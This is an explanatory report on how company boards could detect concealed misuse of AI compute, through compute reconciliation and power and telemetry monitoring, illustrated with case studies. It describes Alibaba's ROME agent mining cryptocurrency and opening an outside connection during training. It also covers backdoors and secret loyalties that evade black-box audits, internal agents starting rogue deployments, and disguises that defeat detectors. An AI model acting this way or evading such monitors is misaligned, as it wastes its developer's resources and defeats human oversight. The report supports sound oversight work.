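# How boards investigate concealed misuse of computing power at AI developers

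## What counts as concealed misuse of compute, and why would a board investigate it?

Concealed misuse of compute is the use of an AI developer's computing power for a purpose that the company's records omit or misdescribe, which hides it from people entitled to know. An employee, an executive or one of the developer's own AI systems may be responsible. The purposes range from running a private business on the company's chips to secretly training a model. Management handles most misconduct inside a company, but the board of directors investigates when managers are themselves under suspicion or the suspected misuse is too serious to leave to them. Few directors could understand the technical records without help.

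### Compute and who allocates it

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, the specialised processors (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) on which developers build and run their models. Engineers measure it in GPU-hours or FLOP. A GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour, whether or not it does useful work, so a thousand chips reserved for thirty days come to 720,000 GPU-hours. FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations that a job performs.

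A model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is a computing job that creates a model or changes its weights. This includes fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller body of data. Developers also use compute for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

Compute is an AI developer's largest expense. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent a total of $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference. Compute therefore made up roughly 70 percent of the company's spending. These figures are approximate because they rest on press reports of the company's own projections late in the year.

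Compute also determines who can build a powerful model. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* reports the OpenAI president's view that the lab with the most compute will eventually win if the leading labs' models keep improving quickly and at about the same pace. Brockman was talking about rivalry between companies, but something similar holds within a company, where someone who controls a large block of chips can build things that colleagues without the chips cannot.

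Developers therefore ration compute. OpenAI gives teams compute through a regular budget that it reassesses every quarter, according to Fortune (2024). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) from the safety research group Apollo Research, places decisions such as whether to start a costly training run with senior people: chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of scaling policies, and safety and security committees.

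### Waste, unauthorised use, concealed use and broken promises

A lot of compute is wasted without anyone having done wrong. A board can distinguish these cases from misuse by asking whether someone with the authority to approve the use did so, and whether the records of it are accurate.

| | Approval from someone with authority? | Accurate records? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | Yes | Yes | A job crashes on Friday night and its thousand chips stand idle until Monday |
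| Unauthorised use | No | Yes | An engineer runs a personal project under her own name without asking anyone |
| Concealed use | Yes or no | No | A team trains a new model and logs the job as routine testing |
| Authorised use that breaks a promise | Yes | Yes | A company pledges a share of its compute to safety research and budgets for less |

Compute use can be concealed whether or not it was authorized. A chief executive may have the power to approve any training run and still hide one by having staff record it as something else. The approval does not excuse the concealment, because the directors or a safety committee may have had a right to know what the run was for. But a wrong label alone is weak evidence of concealment. Researchers in a hurry reuse old project codes, so an investigator has to work out whether a false entry came from haste or from a wish to mislead.

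The last row resembles a real case. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, it committed 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to the team's work over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with that work told Fortune that the team never received this compute and got far less through the ordinary budget. If their account is right, OpenAI budgeted less than it had publicly pledged, which it could have done without falsifying any logs. Directors could examine a complaint like that by comparing the budget with the announcement, but when compute use is concealed, they cannot assume that the budget or the logs are accurate.

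### Purposes and actors

The simplest motive is private gain, such as when someone mines cryptocurrency on the company's chips or sells time on them. The same motive can lead to larger-scale diversion to another company, such as when an executive lets a firm they have a stake in use the company's data centre. In both cases the loss is mainly financial and grows with the number of GPU-hours used.

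An undisclosed model is a different problem because the company pays for a training run, but somebody keeps the resulting model out of the company's inventory and so out of the safety tests it applies to its other models. The sum may be trivial. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the thousand chips for thirty days would cost about $2.2 million, or 0.05 percent of what Anthropic reportedly spent on training in 2025. An accountant looking only for material losses could reasonably ignore an amount that small.

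A tampered model is one that everybody knows exists but whose behaviour somebody has secretly changed. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Subversion can be as crude as a political slant, or it can be a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a particular phrase or signal sets it off. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). An insider who slips such documents into an approved training run adds almost nothing to the compute it uses. The run's record would then give the correct number of GPU-hours but a false description of the run.

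Who misuses the compute determines what there is to hide and from whom. An ordinary employee has access to chips but limited authority, and must hide the computing job from a supervisor or disguise it as part of a legitimate project. An executive may be able to approve the job, choose its label and discourage questions about it.

AI agents are the newest potential misusers of compute. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with its own access to tools, which at AI developers include those that launch computing jobs. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flag some 100,000 transcripts of agent activity at the company each week, and staff read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an agent with authority over experiments could use compute against the company's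 interests, for instance to improve its own hacking skills and get around safeguards. They also say that decisions have been delegated to agents less than work has, so an agent starting a very large run on its own initiative remains a future concern. However, their report quotes an assessment that internal agents plausibly already have the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which copies of AI systems run outside the company's control.

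### The argument about secret loyalties

The most alarming form of tampering is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in a model to serve a particular person or group against the model's stated purpose. The paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls that person or group the "principal" and lists AI company executives and hostile states as possible principals. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the case for worrying about executives in particular. It describes how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize control of a country.

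Forethought grants that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model would be very hard today, because it takes a great deal of technical work and somebody would probably notice. Automation weakens that safeguard. Once AI systems do the research and development themselves, a chief executive with exclusive control over them could order them to insert the loyalty, with few human colleagues left to notice. The first loyal generation could then build the same loyalty into the next, and so on until their descendants were at work in government and the armed forces. Outside auditors might miss it because their own AI tools lagged behind the developer's or because the developer gave them too little access to the model's internals and training data.

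Forethought expects senior figures to have significant influence over how compute is allocated, and thinks they may be able to direct more of it to their own projects. It proposes, among other remedies, that developers share information on who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. The recipients would include a significant number of employees, officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors, and the public would get redacted versions. Forethought does not list boards among the recipients, but it separately recommends strong, independent boards as a way to spread decisions within a company.

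Disclosure of this kind would probably help more against undisclosed models than against tampered ones. A large undeclared run creates a discrepancy between the compute a company has paid for and the compute it can explain, but tampering inside an approved run may not.

These concerns are still largely speculative. Forethought says that all its risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of the time, and Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf. The closest thing to a real case is weak evidence. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper on secret loyalties and has the same authors, mentions the episode but notes that xAI called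 the behaviour unintended. Under the paper's definition, someone must cause a secret loyalty on purpose, so if xAI's account is right, Grok 4 did not have one.

The components already work on a small scale. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned freely available models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. The models behaved as ordinary assistants until a user showed extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on, and then encouraged the user to act. They did this in about 70 percent of test conversations that met this condition and almost never in similar conversations that did not. Lamerton and Roger then tried to uncover the behaviour with a fixed set of tests that relied only on the models' outputs. These tests detected nothing without the politician's name, and the best of them succeeded in 17 percent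 of attempts with it. Checking the training data worked better and identified planted examples even when they were a small fraction of the data, although precision fell as the fraction shrank.

The experiment used small models with one narrow behavior, much more limited than a system that looks for its own opportunities to help someone who secretly controls it. It is still relevant to a board because the evidence that revealed the tampering was in the training data, which outsiders testing the finished product do not normally see.

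Timing is the other part of the reply. Forethought's argument depends on the automation of AI research, which has advanced quickly since April 2025. By Anthropic's measure, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People still set the overall direction. But controls that depend on human colleagues noticing something odd become less effective as that share grows, and it is easier to introduce new controls before anyone has a reason to resist them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore asks developers to adopt strict access controls on model training that also apply to executives.

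Directors do not have to settle this dispute before they act. If compute makes up most of a developer's spending, false records of its use are false records of the company's main expense, whatever the motive. The motive is also what directors are least likely to know at the start, because mislabelled GPU-hours may look much the same whether they were used to mine cryptocurrency or to train a model.

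### Who would investigate

The board of directors has final authority over the company's affairs and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Management is the chief executive and the other executives who run the company day to day. The audit committee is the standing committee of the board that oversees financial reporting, the outside auditor and complaints about accounting. A special committee is a temporary committee of independent directors whose mandate the board defines by resolution. Internal audit is a staff function that tests the company's controls. It normally reports its findings to the board or the audit committee and answers to a senior executive on administrative matters.

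The security team and a manager would normally deal with an engineer who mines cryptocurrency over a weekend. The board has reason to take over when the suspect could influence an inquiry run by management, when the suspicion concerns a model whose release could do serious harm, or when the company may have relied on false records in what it told investors or regulators.

There appears to be no public record of a board-led inquiry into a hidden training run at a leading AI developer. That is weak evidence that none has taken place, since companies often keep internal investigations confidential. Without a public example, any account of how such an inquiry would go has to draw on documented cases of diverted computing power, company law, and how boards have handled other kinds of misconduct.

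## What do the known cases of diverted or misused compute show?

Five documented cases come close to what a board might have to investigate. Four concern companies that develop AI, and one a public research agency. None involves a secretly trained model. These are only the cases that came to light, so they cannot show how common misuse is.

### Tesla's redirected chips

In late 2023 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and controlled the social network X and the AI developer xAI, had Nvidia send X about 12,000 AI chips meant for Tesla. CNBC revealed this on 4 June 2024, citing internal Nvidia documents. Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X* reports that, according to a December memo, Tesla would in exchange get 12,000 chips that X had ordered for January and June. According to CNBC, the change delayed the delivery of more than $500 million worth of processors to Tesla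 by months.

Tesla therefore lost time, and the value of that time depends on whether it could have used the chips. Running 12,000 chips for a month comes to 8.64 million GPU-hours, or about $26 million at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. But if the chips had nowhere to run, Tesla lost little. According to Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024), Musk confirmed the diversion on the day CNBC reported it and wrote that Tesla had no place to turn the chips on. Data Center Dynamics quotes a post in which he said they would have sat in a warehouse while Tesla finished a factory extension that would house 50,000 of them. An investigator could check this against construction and power records for Tesla's sites.

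Musk and some Nvidia staff knew about the swap, but Tesla's investors apparently did not. On an earnings call on 23 April 2024, Musk said that Tesla would increase its stock of these chips from 35,000 to 85,000 by the end of the year. Automotive Dive points out that he did not mention the diversion. Nvidia employees wrote in internal emails that his remarks conflicted with Tesla's bookings. It is unclear whether Tesla's directors knew.

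Musk had a personal interest in the companies that got the chips early, so his approval could not settle whether the swap was fair to Tesla. A board would want to know whether directors without such an interest had agreed to it. The reports do not suggest that anyone falsified Tesla's books.

Neither Tesla's board nor a regulator appears to have published an inquiry into the swap. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited CNBC's report in a letter to the board about Musk's conflicts of interest. On 13 June 2024 a pension fund and other shareholders filed a derivative suit in Delaware against Musk and Tesla's directors. In such a suit, shareholders sue a company's leaders on its behalf, and any damages normally go to the company. The plaintiffs called it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competing company and divert talent and resources to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI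 Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024). They also counted at least 11 employees who had left Tesla for xAI, National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion* reports. The defendants called the claims "a laundry list of disagreements" that had nothing to do with breaches of duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025).

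On 13 April 2026, a Delaware judge dismissed the combined case without deciding who was right, because a Tesla bylaw requires such suits to be brought in Texas. The judge applied the bylaw even though the conduct came before Tesla moved its legal home there, according to Jarvis (2026) in *Tesla Wins Chancery Suit Dismissal After Move To Texas*. The shareholders appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May, Price (2026) reported in *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*, and no decision appears to have been publicly reported since. If they lose, they face a less favorable forum in Texas, which now lets companies restrict derivative suits, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) explains.

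### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The dispute over the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received is partly about what the company had promised. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main research bet on the problem but expected many other teams to contribute.

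Both the team and the executives who set its budget knew roughly how much compute it was getting. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team also asked for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity that researchers can request between quarterly budgets. According to his sources, senior executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

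People outside the company learned of the shortfall from the staff. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's article in Fortune followed four days later. Five of his sources said the problem had worsened after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

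It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise because, according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer had 10,000 GPUs when it made such a pledge. If the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years, the researchers should have had 2,000 GPUs in the first year. If it meant 5 percent a year, they should have had 500. If the company could give 1 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth, 100 would have been enough. Giving the team less than 20 percent in a given year would by itself break the promise only if the full share was due every year and was meant for this team.

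Who should receive the compute also became contentious. Five US senators (2024) wrote to OpenAI on 22 July to ask whether it planned to honour the pledge and, if so, what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Altman then said in a post, reproduced by NDTV, that the commitment covered safety efforts across the entire company.

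In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected several teams to contribute, which partly supports Altman. But it also described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate from the new team's work. Counting all of that safety work towards the 20 percent would make the pledge much easier to meet.

To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much each team has received since, and which work the company counted as safety research. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of this. Its directors could have asked for all of it, but there is no public sign that they investigated. The four years run until July 2027, so on the most lenient reading the company still has time to comply.

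### ByteDance's intern

According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, alleges that an intern sabotaged one of its training projects by tampering with the code in June and July 2024. The company says the intern, a doctoral student, did so because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance dismissed him in August. Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* reports that the company also informed his university and industry associations.

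The wider public heard about it in October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media and ByteDance confirmed the dismissal (Fortune, 2024). The rumours put the damage at millions of dollars and thousands of GPUs. ByteDance rejected those claims, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, and said the interference had affected a research project but no official projects or other business.

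In November news broke that ByteDance was suing the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) calls it unusual to sue an intern for so much. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1.1 million would pay for a thousand chips for about fifteen days. However, the claim may also cover staff time and other losses, so it is a poor measure of the compute ByteDance lost.

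Almost everything public about the damage comes from ByteDance, which carried out the investigation and is now the plaintiff. It had a reason to play down the damage when it answered the rumours and has a reason to emphasise it in court. No court appears to have published a judgment that would settle how much damage was done. ByteDance also does not seem to have explained how it found the tampering or traced it to the intern. An explanation would have been useful because a sabotaged training run can look normal in the usage records.

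### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

ROME is an open-source AI agent that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba trained to write software and do other tasks with tools. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns the behaviour that scores well. During training, the agent ran code inside a sandbox, a computing environment designed to isolate it from other systems.

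*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an AI agent acted outside its limits during training. It used some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, and in one instance it opened a remote connection to an outside address. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

The researchers' first warning came early one morning from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from the graphs that track a model's training progress. The firewall, which filters network traffic, had flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team initially treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network or a break-in from outside.

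But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The model's logs contained the steps that had produced the traffic.

Alibaba's researchers investigated their own system and published the results in a long technical paper. They give no figures for the GPU-hours lost, the money mined or the number of training runs affected. They describe the behaviour as a spontaneous side effect of reinforcement learning, a claim that outsiders cannot easily verify. The training tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories, so code from one of those repositories could in principle have contributed to the behaviour, although the researchers say the agent itself initiated the relevant steps.

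The episode is still the clearest public example of an AI system using its developer's compute without authorization. The evidence of concealment is weaker, because the researchers do not report that ROME falsified any records. The firewall could detect the mining because a miner normally has to exchange data with an outside network to get paid. An agent that trained a model and left the weights on the company's own storage would not need to exchange data with an outside network.

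### A contractor at an Australian research agency

Insiders have also mined cryptocurrency on their employers' machines. In January 2018 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor for data archiving and software support, which gave him access to its supercomputers. He soon began using them to mine cryptocurrency for himself. iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* reports that he ran 2,903 scripts on two machines and generated A$9,422 in just over a month. CSIRO put the cost of the lost capacity at A$76,668, about eight times what he mined, so a board that judged such a case by the culprit's profit would badly underestimate its seriousness.

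There is no sign that anyone else at CSIRO knew about the mining. According to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), CSIRO noticed that its systems were seriously impaired and immediately reported it. Police searched the contractor's home in March 2018, and he admitted what he had done almost at once. He pleaded guilty in February 2020. That September a magistrate gave him a 15-month sentence to serve in the community, including 300 hours of community service.

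Little about the case is in dispute because the defendant pleaded guilty. The magistrate found that the mining slowed the computers but did not permanently impair CSIRO's operations. Several organisations shared the computers, including the Royal Australian Navy and a medical research institute, so the mining took capacity from other people's work. At an AI developer, a team that misused chips reserved for its own projects might not slow anyone else down.

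### How each case came to light

| Case | First known sign | Who had that evidence | Who has established the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's chips | Internal documents at Nvidia | The supplier | Musk confirmed the diversion, but no court has ruled on whether it was wrong |
| OpenAI's pledge | Complaints from staff | Members of the team and others familiar with its work | Nobody outside the company |
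| ByteDance's intern | Not public | ByteDance | Only ByteDance, so far as is known |
| ROME | Firewall alerts | Alibaba's cloud business | The researchers who trained the agent |
| CSIRO's contractor | Impaired supercomputers | CSIRO | Police and a court |

There is no public evidence that a routine check of compute records raised the alarm in any of these cases. ROME's researchers did use such records, but only to explain an alert from another system. Someone investigating a developer should therefore look early for evidence the suspect had no way to edit. For example, Musk could redirect Tesla's order, but he did not control what Nvidia's employees wrote to one another about it.

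The seniority of the people involved may also have affected how the cases were handled, because a company can investigate an intern more easily than its own chief executive. ByteDance dismissed its intern within about two months of the alleged tampering, and police searched the contractor's home within about two months of his hiring. The disputes over decisions by senior executives at Tesla and OpenAI, which journalists made public, remain unresolved more than two years later. Part of the difference is legal, since mining on an employer's supercomputer is plainly misconduct, while executives normally have wide discretion over where chips go.

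The cases probably overrepresent misuse that is easy to notice. Cryptocurrency mining slows shared machines and sends traffic to outside networks, and a diverted shipment leaves records at the supplier. A small training run logged under an approved project's name might leave none of these signs, so the public record could easily be missing runs that were successfully concealed.

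## What can compute records reveal, and what can they miss?

An investigator looking for a hidden training run compares the developer's compute accounting with records that the suspect could not edit. Compute accounting means the internal records that tie each GPU-hour to a person, project, approval and cost. The comparison can expose a large run that nobody recorded, but it is much less likely to expose a small run, or a run of any size recorded under a false purpose.

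*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer uses. It treats identifying the kind of job the customer ran as a separate task, called "workload classification". A board needs both, because the amount of compute does not show what it was used for.

### The records behind a job

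Suppose a researcher wants 1,000 chips for ten days, or 240,000 GPU-hours. She submits a request that gives the job's purpose, the number of chips and the expected duration, and someone with a compute budget approves it. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that do scientific research. The system keeps a registry of these details and uses the expected duration to calculate how far each job has overrun. If nobody entered an expected duration, the system leaves the overrun undefined, so that the job does not appear to be on schedule.

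The scheduler is the software that queues jobs, assigns chips to them and starts them. For each job, it logs the user's account, the chips used, the start and end times, and a project code that charges the job to a team's budget. The scheduler normally generates the times, but the user often chooses the project code. An investigator should therefore trust the times more than the code, unless the suspect is an administrator who could edit the whole entry.

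Next, the finance department records a cost. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's invoice can supply a count of GPU-hours from outside the company. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers add up each customer's jobs and check the total against the hours they billed. The invoice is less informative if the contract charges for a block of chips whether or not the customer uses them. If the developer owns its chips, there is no invoice for their use. Accountants spread the purchase price over the chips' expected life as depreciation, and the monthly charge is normally the same whether the chips train a model or stand idle.

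The job also leaves traces outside the accounting system. Chips draw power, servers exchange data over the network, and training jobs save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that let a job resume after a crash. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storage logs may show a model that the company's inventory omits. Different people often control these records. The owner of the data centre may hold the power readings while a storage team keeps the file logs, so a suspect would have to falsify records consistently across several systems. Investigators can use the logs only if someone preserves them before the company routinely deletes them.

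### Reconciling the totals

Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept records of the same quantity and explaining every difference. For a developer's chips, the basic identity is:

installed GPU-hours = recorded jobs + idle time + downtime + unexplained remainder

Installed GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours in the period. Idle time covers working GPUs that no job has reserved, and downtime covers GPUs that are broken or under maintenance. The table below uses invented figures to show how a month might look for a developer with 100,000 GPUs.

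| | GPU-hours over 30 days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded jobs | 61,200,000 | 85% |
| Idle time | 7,200,000 | 10% |
| Downtime | 2,880,000 | 4% |
| Unexplained remainder | 720,000 | 1% |
| Installed GPU-hours | 72,000,000 | 100% |

No leading developer appears to publish its idle time or downtime, so it is unclear how small a remainder a well-run company could achieve.

The calculation works only if someone measures idle time and downtime directly. If staff label every hour missing from the scheduler as idle, they will count any unrecorded job as idle time, and the remainder will always be zero. *Research-Native by Construction* has a sensible rule for its own accounts, which is to enter an unreported figure as unknown, not zero.

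Investigators also need to check the number of installed chips. Chips that arrived but never entered the company's register are missing from both sides of the identity, so the totals can balance without them. An investigator could compare serial numbers in the data centre with the supplier's delivery records, which the company's staff cannot easily change.

Researchers who work on international AI agreements have proposed using the same reasoning on a larger scale. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure hardware that would issue a receipt for every job. If the receipts added up to a data centre's total capacity and none was for a prohibited training run, the owner could prove that no such run took place. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could rule out covert development if they accounted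 for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips were being used for other work. A board also has to account for nearly all of the developer's chips and verify what they were used for, and the second task is harder.

### What one percent could hide

An engineer can estimate how much computation the unexplained 1 percent in the table could represent by converting GPU-hours into FLOP. The conversion multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed it achieves and by the time it runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses a peak of 10^15 operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. If jobs achieve 40 percent of that peak, one GPU-hour provides 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

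At that rate, the 720,000 unexplained GPU-hours in the earlier example (1,000 chips for thirty days, at about $2.2 million) could be enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP. That is about three times the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP that Shavit gives for training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If a developer normally explains all but 0.5% of its GPU-hours, the unexplained share would triple to 1.5%.

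A fine-tuning run of 10^21 FLOP is a thousand times smaller. It needs about 700 GPU-hours, or seven hours on 100 chips. That is 0.001 percent of the month's total and costs about $2,100 at the same $3 per GPU-hour. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. The largest model in Lamerton and Roger's experiment on secret loyalties had 32 billion weights. By this rule, the run could train a model of that size on about 5 billion tokens.

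Ordinary errors would hide a gap of that size. If a scheduler rounds start and end times to the nearest minute, the entry for a single job on 10,000 chips can be wrong by up to 167 GPU-hours, and the errors from five such jobs could add up to the whole run. Totals can therefore expose a large hidden run but not a small one, even if it is dangerous.

### Runs with a false description

Concealed use can be unrecorded or misdescribed. An unrecorded job makes the recorded total lower than actual use, though the difference may be too small to notice. If the job is recorded but misdescribed, the totals still match. For example, an engineer could fine-tune a model to favour a politician and log the job as a routine test of a coding assistant. The scheduler entry, the budget charge and the power readings would all be consistent, because only the job's stated purpose is false.

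Someone could also run a hidden job on chips already reserved for another job. GPU-hours measure how long a chip is reserved, so a chip that answers customers' requests at 40 percent of capacity counts the same as one at full capacity. A second job could use the unused capacity without adding any GPU-hours to the accounts.

To catch either trick, an investigator has to find out what the chips were doing. Most research on this question concerns an outside inspector who checks compliance with a treaty at a facility the operator fully controls. A board has better access, because the company owns or rents the machines and directors can ask for its internal logs. But a board also faces a problem that many of these studies leave out, which is that AI developers routinely train models for legitimate purposes. Proof that some chips were training a model would therefore not by itself incriminate anyone.

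### Recognising work from power and network data

The simplest measurement is total electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to exclude. The answer depends on how much the energy cost of an operation can vary. An operator can run the declared work cheaply, for example on data that makes the circuits switch less often, and spend the energy saved on hidden work. In simplified form, their limit is:

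hidden operations ≤ (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

On Nvidia A100 chips, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one could use as little as 0.51. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42 percent of the machine's capacity. Variation in the energy that work uses could then mask hidden work equal to about 90 percent of capacity, and uncertainty about overheads such as idle power could mask about another 26 percent. The total is 116 percent, which exceeds 100 because the hidden work uses a simpler number format that runs twice as fast.

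That figure is an upper limit that real schedules may never reach. Kimpson and colleagues ran honest and cheating workloads with matching energy use, and hid up to 41 percent of capacity in the cheating ones. The limit fell to 5.9 percent when they assumed, among other things, that the inspector could repeat the declared work under known conditions and that the hidden work resembled parts of a real language model. Even 5.9 percent is almost six times the unexplained remainder in the example above. Measuring total power would therefore add little to a good reconciliation, at least against someone who controls the entire facility. An engineer who slips one job onto a shared cluster can hide much less, because she cannot adjust everyone else's work to save energy.

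Power readings for individual chips are more useful for finding unrecorded jobs. The idle A100s in the study drew between 63 and 96 watts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same researchers, reports about 370 watts for a fully busy one. If a chip drew 370 watts for seven hours while the scheduler listed it as idle, an engineer can see the contradiction however small the job was. This check could catch the $2,100 run that is too small to notice in the monthly totals. It fails if the suspect can alter the readings or put the job on a chip that is already busy.

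Changes in a chip's power use can also indicate what kind of work it is doing. In training, a model processes some data, calculates how its weights should change, and updates them. Inference involves only the first step. In large training runs, many chips repeat this cycle in sync, so the power use of a whole building can rise and fall about once a second.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests a method that tracks the repeating pattern in power use during training, even when the pattern speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. A full day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of the runs disguised this way. In a small test,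 the disguise required 93 percent more compute to train a model equally well.

The simulated data centre devoted about nine-tenths of its peak computing power to one main job, and smaller training jobs ran in the background whether or not the main job was training. The method can therefore detect whether a facility's main job is training, but an insider's secret run would more likely be one of the small background jobs. According to the paper, permitted fine-tuning would also trigger the detector, and power patterns alone would not show which run caused the signal.

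Other researchers have taken measurements from individual chips, where smaller jobs are easier to see.

| Study | Measurement | Result on undisguised work | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Nine built-in readings, such as power and memory use, once a second on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
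| Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | A probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | A similar probe on one H200, compared with recordings of permitted work | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected |

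Even the small error rates behind these accuracy figures would produce many false alarms at a company with many chips. Rahman and Tajdari wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of work that was not training. If that rate held at a developer with 50,000 chips answering customers' requests, the system would wrongly flag about 1,500 of them at any moment. Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. The same rate on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. A developer would have to combine alarms across chips or investigate only those that lasted.

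The disguises that are hardest to detect matter to a board because they resemble small-scale tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble detecting low-rank adaptation, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of weights, when they mixed it with ordinary inference. They solved most of the problem by adding a rule that detects a brief dip in power when the weights update. Rahman and Tajdari had their worst results against disguises designed by someone who had studied the detector. An insider at an AI developer might well have that knowledge. They also assume that nobody can falsify the chips' built-in readings, whereas an external probe does not depend on software that a suspect might control.

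Kimpson's approach comes closest to testing for misdescribed use, because it checks whether the electrical current matches the declared job. It needs no examples of forbidden work, but it does need clean recordings of permitted work, which a suspect could corrupt. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training (90 seconds in total) to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. At a developer, people independent of the teams under scrutiny would therefore have to make the recordings.

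The permitted work in that experiment was inference or idling, on a small model. The experiment did not test whether the method could distinguish an approved training run from a different one under the same name, which is what a board would most need to know. Two fine-tuning runs that use the same model and settings but different text would probably have very similar power patterns. Even the easier task of distinguishing training from inference may become harder, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may stop being clearly separate as their methods change.

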